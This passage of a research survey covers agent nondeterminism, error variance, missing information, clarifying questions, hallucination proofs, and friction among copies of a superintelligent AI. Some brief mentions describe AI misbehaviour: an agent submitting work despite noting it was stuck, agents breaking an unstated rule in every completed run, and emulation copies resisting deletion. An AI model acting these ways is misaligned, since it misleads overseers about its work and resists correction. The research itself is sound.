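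The slowdown has since shrunk a lot. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that most of the variation in output comes from servers switching between kernels as the load changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernels in advance for the expected traffic. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the reproducible modes built into two popular serving programs. It can become several times slower if the traffic changes and nobody retunes it. DeepSeek also built batch-invariant kernels for its latest model family, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

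Developers have their own reason to accept this tradeoff, because rounding differences can ruin training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another recalculates the probabilities of the same tokens to adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, training uses slightly wrong probabilities. In one of Xin's experiments with a small model, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 during training with standard kernels. When both programs used the same fixed kernels, it rose to 0.843.

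These methods guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that give identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. The kernels cover the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but results from other parts of the model may still differ between GPUs.

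The design of some models also lets one user's request affect another's. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if a subnetwork can take only a limited number of tokens at once, where one user's token goes may depend on what other users have sent. Fixing the order of addition doesn't prevent this, but a developer can choose a design without such a limit.

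### From one word to a different outcome

The wording of a model's response can change without changing its final answer. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems, or 60%, but the final answer changed on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. On short problems like these, rounding is a minor cause of error.

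Randomness matters more for an agent, because its early words determine what it looks at next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on real software bugs, using three open models and two harnesses. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. The runs diverged before either had used a tool, so the environment can't have caused the divergence.

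Turning off sampling, by setting the temperature to zero, delayed such splits but didn't prevent them. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, two runs typically diverged at token 5 with sampling and at token 56 without it. Benchmark scores varied between runs at least as much without sampling as with it. For example, Qwen3-32B solved from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks in ten supposedly identical runs at temperature zero. The Princeton group also found inconsistent behavior with sampling off, in the models that allowed that setting. Rerunning such an experiment with batch-invariant kernels and a frozen copy of the environment would show how much of the variation comes from numerical differences.

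Some differences between runs don't matter. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks and repeated each one ten times. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with a similarity score of 0.87 out of 1, but the details they entered into those tools were less alike (0.69). A change in the wording of a web search may be harmless, but a change in the amount of a refund probably isn't.

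### Repeating the same mistake

Suppose a company removes every source of randomness from an agent that handles expense claims, but the agent wrongly treats hotel breakfasts as an expense that can't be reimbursed. It will now reject every breakfast claim in exactly the same words. The company can replay any decision to find its cause, but employees still won't be reimbursed for their breakfasts.

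More consistent agents tend to repeat their errors. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking up several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent, and 61% of its errors were on questions where it kept taking the same steps to a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent model, the figure was 25%. However, on the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent "errors" were correct answers that the scoring program rejected over details such as "and" in place of "&".

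Even an agent without randomness can change its answer when one word of the prompt changes, because only identical input guarantees the same answer. Cooper and colleagues discovered this by accident when a set of tests ran past midnight. The standard prompt for one of their models, from the Llama 3.2 family, includes the date, so up to 37.6% of the prompts produced different answers on different GPUs. The answers would have matched if the date had stayed the same. An agent's prompt also contains file listings, clock times and error messages, so the agent hardly ever gets the same input twice.

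### What share of the errors is random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, like a person who is a "hot mess." To measure this, they split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The study defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. It equals 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

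The measure is easiest to understand for a task with only two outcomes. If the agent fails with probability q, the squared error averages q, bias² is q² and variance is q(1 − q), so incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 1 − q. Over many tasks, incoherence is the chance that rerunning a failed task would succeed. Of the two agents that each get 90% of invoices right, the one that always fails on foreign currencies has an incoherence of 0, and the one that fails at random has an incoherence of 0.9. If the second agent improves until it fails only 1% of the time, its incoherence rises to 0.99, so the share of variance can go up even as errors become ten times rarer.

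Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, each model answered every question at least 30 times.

In every setting, incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of the reason could be that hard questions need more reasoning. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model incoherent, because a model may both reason for longer and give varying answers when it is unsure. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

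The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions a smaller share of those errors was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for a function's lowest point. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude in a revised blog post that the relationship between intelligence and incoherence is inconsistent, and that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

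Critics objected that the measure captures little of what people ordinarily mean by coherence, which is the ability to pursue a goal steadily through a long task. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever fail. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent. An AI that could outmaneuver all of humanity might score as more incoherent than a human. The critics also thought the first version of the blog post overstated what the experiments showed about superintelligent AI.

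Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, conceded that parts of the blog post were sloppy and revised it to stress that the measure concerns only the makeup of the errors, not their number, but he defended the research itself. He argued that AI companies' efforts to reduce total error don't determine what kind of errors remain. If those errors are mostly variance, an AI that pursues a wrong goal on one run is less likely to pursue the same goal on the next, which he considers safer. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to how more capable systems will behave.

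The critics are right that the word "incoherence" is misleading, and the researchers have accepted that it caused confusion. Sohl-Dickstein's point about the makeup of errors still holds, but it concerns which kind of failure to expect. Whether randomness is permanent depends on the amount of variance rather than its share of the error. In the study, variance fell as models grew. On the hardest questions it fell more slowly than bias, but the researchers did not find a level at which it stopped falling.

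Newer models show a similar split between easy and hard tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra makes few errors on elementary questions and mostly repeats them from run to run, while Claude Opus 5.5 often solves a difficult programming task on one run and fails it on the next.

### Stability across OpenAI's models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured how stable a model's decision is when the same choice is repeated or posed differently. The model chose between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens, a made-up currency, and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and calculated the payment at which the model switched from the gamble to the sure payment. They also varied the order of the options, the answer format, whether the model saw all the payments together, and whether it explained its reasoning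 first.

The researchers tested 15 OpenAI models of different sizes, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. The switching point varied less between repetitions in almost every new generation, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Changes in how the choice was posed also had less effect on newer models, though some of the smaller GPT-5.4 models were exceptions. The full-size models also became less cautious. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, well below the gamble's average payout of 10, while GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, which is as close to risk-neutral as a test in whole tokens can show.

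Mikaelson and colleagues think the two changes are connected. A model that calculates the average payout gets 10 however the question is worded, but the wording can sway a model that relies on a general attitude to risk. Earlier models were indeed closer to neutral when they were shown all the payments together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

If that explanation is right, the improvement may not carry over to decisions without an obvious formula. In more realistic scenarios, the models' choices were stable when the prompt included a firm consequence, such as a bridge closing if its funding fell below a certain level. Their choices shifted several times as much when the prompt gave only a quantity, such as revenue, without specifying whether to maximize it or be careful. Adding "your goal is to maximize X" changed some of the answers.

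Leading models have also not become equally stable. Over repeated runs, the switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Changing how the choice was presented moved Opus 5's switching point by as much as 1.46 tokens but barely moved the other three. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but a higher figure on this measure means less stability.) The trend across OpenAI's models is good evidence that sensitivity to wording can fall a long way, but because it rests on one simple gamble, it is weak evidence about how far that sensitivity has fallen in ordinary work.

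### A changing environment

Some of the variation in agents' behavior comes from changes in the world between runs, which no kernel or training method can prevent. If an agent looks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon at nine o'clock and again at ten, a different flight may be the cheapest the second time, and a good agent should choose it. Removing this kind of variation would make the agent worse.

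Developers can still reproduce a past run by saving every tool result and feeding the same results back to the agent. This helps them find out why the run failed, but the agent will face a new situation with the next customer's request.

The environment causes errors when it changes after the agent has checked it. An agent may see one seat left on a flight, spend a minute filling in the passenger's details and find that somebody else has bought the seat. More skill doesn't remove the gap between looking and acting, although a faster agent makes it shorter. The airline can prevent this error by holding the seat for ten minutes, much as databases lock a record during an update. These remedies depend on whoever runs the other system, and many things can't be locked, such as the weather or a competitor's prices.

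### When randomness is useful

Some randomness is worth keeping because it can help an agent complete tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of software tasks per attempt at a temperature of 1, but only 20.4% at a temperature of zero. Always choosing the most likely token may lead this model into dead ends that sampling would avoid. The effect isn't general, since another model, Devstral-2, did equally well with and without sampling.

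Randomness is most useful when an agent can make several attempts and a verifier can identify a successful one. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. If the five attempts had been identical, they would have solved no more tasks than one. Unpredictability can also help against an opponent, as in poker, where a player who never bluffs is easy to beat.

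Developers can have both this kind of variety and reproducible results. The "random" draws come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at a temperature of 1 with each of three models, then replayed them under different server loads, and every replay matched the original answer. An engineer could run an agent with five seeds to get five different attempts, then replay a failed one exactly, as long as the tool results were also saved.

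## Do ambiguity and missing information set a limit that skill cannot remove?

If nothing an agent can consult shows which of two things a person meant, even a perfectly skilled agent can only pick the likelier one. This limit is lasting, but it depends on what information the agent has at the time, and a skilled agent can often get more. In experiments from 2026, agents succeeded less often when researchers left details out of the instructions, but agents that could ask questions recovered much of that loss. Newer models are much better at asking. Errors remain when the agent has no sign that information is missing, when the person hasn't decided what they want, or when there is no time to wait for an answer.

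### The best possible guess

Suppose a manager tells an agent to send the quarterly report to Chen, and the company has two Chens. Of the last 20 reports, 19 went to the Chen in finance. Without other evidence, the agent's best guess is right about 95% of the time. A poor agent could do worse, for instance by choosing at random, but no agent could do better, because thinking harder about the same evidence doesn't add to it. In general, the best possible success rate is the probability of the likeliest intention:

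maxᵢ P(intention i | everything the agent can find out).

A larger task may contain many such choices. If there are ten, and the agent guesses each one right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 90%, the agent would have to ask the person about eight of the ten.

This calculation assumes that the choices are independent and that the person cares about all of them. A client who wants a plain layout probably wants plain lettering too, so one correct guess makes the next more likely. The doubt may also lie in only a few choices. If eight of the ten were certain and the agent had a 77% chance of guessing each of the other two correctly, its chance of getting all ten right would again start at about 60%, but two questions would remove all the doubt. An agent that can tell which of its guesses are uncertain therefore needs to ask far fewer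 questions.

### Who knows the answer?

An ambiguous sentence is often clear in context. If the report is about the budget and only one Chen sits on the budget committee, the agent can work out which Chen the manager meant. An agent that has worked with the manager for a year may not notice the ambiguity.

Models already fill many gaps this way, but not dependably. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out. Prompts with gaps were also twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Stating every requirement didn't consistently help, partly because requirements can conflict and partly because models have trouble following long lists of instructions.

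When the context doesn't show what a person wants, the agent can ask, but this only helps if the person knows the answer. Someone who orders "a modern website" may have no opinion about the menu until they see one. Even a highly skilled agent can't discover a preference that doesn't exist yet. It can help the person form one, for example by building three rough versions overnight, and the easier such drafts become to make, the less it matters that the person started out undecided. But people also change their minds after approving a draft.

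In real projects, requirements can take a long time to emerge. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations between clients and freelance programmers on Upwork. Of the requirements missing from the client's first request, an average of 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. The conversations don't show how many of those late requirements the client had in mind from the start.

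Most experiments on clarifying questions avoid this problem because the researchers write down the correct answer in advance and have a simulated user reveal it on request. Their results therefore show how much asking helps when people know what they want.

### What agents gain by asking

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents vague descriptions of software faults and found that interacting with a user improved performance by up to 74%. Three studies from 2026 also compared the results with how agents perform when they have all the information.

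Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks that leading models could usually do and deleted one or two pieces of information from each, such as a file's location or the meaning of "top customers." Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps or contradictions into each task, most of which an agent would notice only after starting work. One database question referred to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick." Li's group based 100 tasks on Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent decided when to stop questioning a simulated client, then had to write the software without further help.

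| Study and model | Information missing | Missing, but able to ask | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2, software repair | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, database queries | 5% at most | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, software repair | 5% at most | 9% | 69% |
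| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Li's figures are for a single run, while the others count a task as solved if one of three runs succeeds. GPT-5.2 appears to do better with gaps than without because the two figures cover slightly different sets of tasks.

This is close to the experiment proposed at the start of this report, which varies skill and information separately. Complete requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success from 6% to 75%, while the two models in Li's comparison never differed by more than ten points. Most of the failures without a client therefore came from missing information. Once the agents could ask questions, the causes of failure were more evenly divided. Luna failed on a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, and on roughly another quarter because it hadn't obtained or understood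 something the client would have told it.

The scores in Trinh's study are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs. Given three runs, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, close to its actual 39%. The same calculation gives under 1% for GPT-5.4, which scored 17%, so its successes must have been concentrated on certain tasks.

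Agents can also misunderstand the answers they get. Li and colleagues later tested the agents on requirements that the client had fully explained, and the agents described 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrongly, depending on the model.

### Do agents ask when they should?

Models from early 2026 differed widely in how often they asked questions. In Pu's software repair tests, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of runs and gained 22 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without noticing a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps but didn't always act on them. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

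Trinh's group thought models failed to ask questions because developers had not trained them to, and tested this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. During training, the model received a reward for each question about information that was really missing and a small penalty for each irrelevant one. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something general about recognizing missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model with only eight billion parameters to ask about vague software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

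Newer commercial models do much better on the same benchmark. In the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, GPT-5.4 scores 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 32% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38%, Opus 5 57% and Fable 5.2 77%. Meta's Muse Wonder leads with 80%, about what Opus 4.6 averaged in the original study when it had all the information. Scale Labs doesn't label the score, but it is probably the share of tasks solved, since GPT-5.4's figure matches its result on that measure in the study. Opus 4.6's figure is well above its earlier 24%, so the conditions may have changed. Developers could also have trained on the two thirds of the tasks that are public. Even so, a rise this large within a year is strong evidence that failure to ask isn't a lasting limit.

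Agents ask much less in some other tests. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of ordinary computer use, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of the runs where users wanted information, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model passed 5%. Only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), which tests coding assistants over long conversations, most models asked for input on fewer than 20% of turns. Claude Opus 5 did so on 66%, which helped it work out what users wanted. HiL-Bench tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs them to ask about anything they can't resolve, which probably explains part of the difference. In real use, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that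 Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

The harness, meaning the software around the model, also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had a version with complete instructions and six versions with something vague or missing. Agents asked for clarification in 27% of runs with one harness and in 9% to 11% with the other three. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model did.

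An agent can ask about missing information only if something reveals that it is missing. When Huang's group removed the goal of a task, success fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, and the researchers estimate that full answers to the agents' questions would have raised it to 36.6%. When they instead removed a rule about what the agent must not do, such as a ban on opening protected material, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about as many as before, but broke the missing rule in every completed run. The agents rarely asked questions because their instructions seemed complete, so answers would have raised success only to 3.2%.

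An agent can't always tell whether it has enough information, but exploring helps it find what's missing. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in Trinh's database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. Exploring won't reveal that an action is forbidden, though, if the action looks like any other. Some of the rules in Huang's test might be obvious to an experienced employee, who would hesitate before opening a colleague's confidential file even if nobody had mentioned a rule against it.

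### Instructions that can't cover every case

Employers have the same problem with people. A cleaning contract doesn't include instructions for a burst pipe, and a longer contract would still omit something. If 20 circumstances might or might not arise during a job, there are more than a million possible combinations, and nobody will write an instruction for each. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation.

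*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete," and that the same is true of the goals people give to AI. Human contracts work reasonably well because people fill the gaps using laws, customs and a sense of what the other party would want. A cleaner may turn off the water, for example, even if the contract doesn't mention it. The paper proposes research on AI that can fill gaps in the same way. If AI could do this, many missing instructions would become a problem of skill, since a model can learn what people usually expect. It would help less where customs conflict or an employer wants something unusual.

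Armies prepare for gaps in orders by telling subordinates the purpose of each order. The U.S. Army definition quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022) describes the commander's intent as a concise statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. It should let subordinates act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned." Suppose a company has orders to take a bridge by noon so that the column behind it can cross the river. If the enemy has destroyed the bridge, the company can't carry out the order, but because it knows the purpose, it can look for a place where the column can ford the river.

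Telling agents the purpose of an instruction helps them in the same way. The instruction to make Times New Roman the default font would have been clear if the user had added "so that all my future letters match." One stated purpose can settle several choices at once. If it raised the agent's chance of guessing right from 95% to 99% on each of the ten choices, the chance of getting them all right would rise from 60% to 90%.

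A statement of intent can itself be unclear. Ettore, in *Commander's Intent Defined*, complains that it is extremely rare to find two Marines who agree on what commander's intent is. The Army's principles of mission command include trust and shared understanding as well as commander's intent, since a short statement works only between people who already understand each other. General Townsend admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere." An agent that starts each task with no memory of the person lacks much of this shared understanding.

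### Facts the model never learned

Missing facts limit a model in much the same way as missing instructions. If a model's training data never mention a person's birthday and it can't look the date up, its best guess is right about once in 365 tries. But the model can say "I don't know." Mathematical proofs that language models must make false statements depend heavily on whether the models are allowed to give that answer.

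Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved that calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur, will make false statements even if their training data contain none. The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so that no pattern lets the model work out the ones it hasn't seen. Such a model makes false statements about as often as such facts are missing from its training data. Statisticians can estimate that share from the facts that appear in the data exactly once, because a large number of them suggests that many more don't appear at all. *Innovation* (2026) points out that when the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, the original result no longer guarantees that the model will make any false statements without a further assumption about how the probabilities are spread.

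The model in this proof doesn't answer questions and can't express uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both features. For arbitrary facts, they proved that with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

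A model that says "I don't know" whenever it isn't sure makes no false statements, and the inequality still holds because δ is large. The usual first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ toward zero, but later training need not keep it there. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had just the first stage. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

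"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the remaining problem to how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know," so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. The paper suggests stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. A model that is 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and none by abstaining.

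*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) contains one of the proofs described at the start of this report, in which mathematicians choose the right answers so that every program gets some questions wrong. The proof assumes that the model learns only from examples of questions and correct answers, so its general theorem doesn't apply to a model that can also use a search engine, a database or a calculator. A model covered by the theorem can refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one it hasn't seen in training, the mathematicians can define the right answer to be something else. This shows that no such model is correct in every imaginable world, but it doesn't give an error rate for the actual world.

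Some of the tasks that Xu's group lists would take too long to complete. A model would need more than a quadrillion lines to write out every sequence of 50 letters using only A and B. A person couldn't do it either, and the right response from both would be an honest refusal.

An agent has to recognize when it lacks the information to answer, and current agents are only moderately good at this. The Princeton group found that agents' confidence ratings barely separated their successes from their failures. In *Era by Eon* (2026), agents answered questions about a company from information hidden in its records. None of the four agents that used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra abstained on the two hardest questions.

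### When waiting is a failure

Asking and abstaining replace a possible error with a delay. Pu and colleagues say that an ideal agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting someone. If p is the chance that the agent's best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess, c the cost of the person's attention and d the cost of the delay, a question that fully settles the matter is worth asking when

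(1 − p) · L > c + d.

With the two Chens, p is 95%. If sending the report to the wrong one would cost the company $200, guessing has an expected cost of $10. If the manager can answer at once and the interruption costs $5, the agent should ask. If the manager is on a plane and a late report would cost $50, the agent should guess.

Agents already ask fewer questions when answering them would burden the user more. When Pu's group told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its average progress rose by 16.7 points.

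People also have limited time to answer agents' questions. If a company has 1,000 agents and each asks one question an hour that takes a minute to answer, answering them will occupy about 17 employees full time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the work. An agent that learns from earlier answers should need to ask less on familiar work, but new kinds of work bring new gaps in what it knows.

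A good agent can reduce the delay without guessing. It can continue with the parts of a task that don't depend on the answer, or take an action it can undo, such as reserving a flight instead of buying the ticket. It can also ask questions before the person leaves for the day, though many gaps appear only once work has begun.

None of this helps when every option, including waiting, has immediate and irreversible effects. An agent that controls part of a power grid during a fault may have two seconds to act and conflicting sensor readings. Waiting for an engineer may let the fault spread, so the agent has to act on its best guess. Its error rate can't fall below the chance that the guess is wrong unless someone installs better sensors or designs the grid to tolerate a mistake.

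## Would copies of a superintelligent AI escape friction?

Copies of a superintelligent AI could probably avoid the friction that comes from tiredness, fear and divided loyalty. They would still have to act on incomplete information, and chance or an opponent could upset their plans. Being alike would also cause some friction, because copies tend to make the same choice even when a job needs different ones. Researchers have measured problems like these in today's teams of agents. But in September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so very large teams can work.

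### The argument for copies

Carl Shulman (2010) gives a detailed version of the argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. The paper is about emulations, software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward, so that no copy would work long enough to get tired. Copies might resist deletion if they cared mainly about their own survival, but those devoted to a shared aim would accept it. Shulman called a group of such devoted copies a superorganism.

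Saved states would also help the employer trust its workers. It could put copies through staged situations until it knew their loyalties, and every later copy would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change a copy's values, so the employer would delete each copy after a limited time. Shulman thought billions of copies managed this way could staff a uniform army, bureaucracy and police force. The talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) extended the idea from emulations to intelligent programs in general.

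In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined people copying their uploaded minds. He later argued in *Superintelligence* that copies with a common goal would avoid many of the coordination problems of human groups. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies similar reasoning to companies. In a passage quoted in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people overlook the collective advantages AIs will have from being digital, which lets developers copy, merge and scale them.

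Together, these writers suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Copies have the same goals, so none of them works for itself.
2. Copies have the same knowledge and interpret an order the same way.
3. Copies don't tire, panic or fear deletion.
4. Copies exchange information quickly.

Human armies and companies lack these traits. Replacing their people with copies should remove friction if those people are its only source, but friction may also come from outside the organization.

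### Watts's three sources of friction

Barry Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argued against American officers who expected sensors and networks to lift the "fog of war." Watts, a retired Air Force officer, had headed part of an official study of air power in the 1991 Gulf War. He judged that the winning side there met about as much friction as the Germans had in conquering France in 1940, despite half a century of better technology. He traced friction to three sources:

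- **Human limits.** People can absorb only so much information, and they absorb less under stress.
- **Missing or scattered information.** Some of the facts that a decision depends on are always somewhere else, or not yet known to anyone.
- **Nonlinear events.** A small difference that nobody noticed can grow until it changes the result of a battle.

Nonlinearity limits prediction even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of one part in 1,000, and the error doubles every day. After ten days, the error is as large as the thing the forecaster wants to predict. If better instruments make the starting error 1,000 times smaller, the forecast lasts only ten days longer. In general, if errors double every d days and the starting error is a fraction ε, the forecast is useful for about

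d · log₂(1/ε) days.

A more intelligent forecaster can use the measurements better, but can't replace measurements that nobody took.

Watts thought the presence of people alone made friction impossible to eliminate. That part of his case doesn't apply to an organization made up entirely of copies. The other two sources of friction remain, and so does a version of the first, since an AI also has limits on what it can take in and work out.

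### Military views of AI and the fog of war

Most military writers who have considered AI expect friction to persist. Hughes thinks AI may even increase the fog of war. Armies tend to respond to helpful technology by demanding more of each soldier, and faster weapons leave less time to check an ambiguous warning. AI also gives an enemy something new to deceive. In one test, a few strips of tape made a driverless car mistake a stop sign for a 45-mph speed limit sign.

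Machines may also misinterpret people's actions. In a RAND Corporation wargame that Hughes describes, human players sometimes withdrew forces to calm a crisis, but the machines were likely to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to exploit. When human players moved forces forward to show determination, the machines tended to treat this as an imminent threat and engage.

In *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, Gardner (2024) argues that new technologies seem to reduce some kinds of friction but amplify others, and may add new ones. Gardner expects friction to last as long as humans are involved in war. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) likewise argues that Western countries trust unmanned systems too much, since flawed people still give the machines their purpose.

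These arguments are strongest for armies that mix people with machines. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, considers what might happen if a conscious, superintelligent AI were in command. Such an AI would adjust to events immediately and never let up. Two such commanders might even calculate who would win a battle and, instead of fighting it, destroy their own forces accordingly. Compagnoni contrasts this with Alloui-Cros's view that the nature of war will stay the same because AI is a tool that speeds war up but can't make complex decisions.

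Compagnoni and Watts disagree less than they first appear to. Compagnoni cites Watts's point that nonlinear events make perfect knowledge impossible, and concludes only that a superintelligent AI would suffer no friction "compared to humans." The imagined battle by calculation also requires each commander to know the other's strength. A commander who expects the calculation to show it losing has a strong reason to hide or exaggerate some of its forces, so the uncertainty would return.

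### Same weights, different jobs

Identical weights don't guarantee that copies share goals, because an agent's behavior also depends on its job and on what it has seen. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every member ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The researchers told the agents that a missed case is fatal, and asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Even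 a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient.

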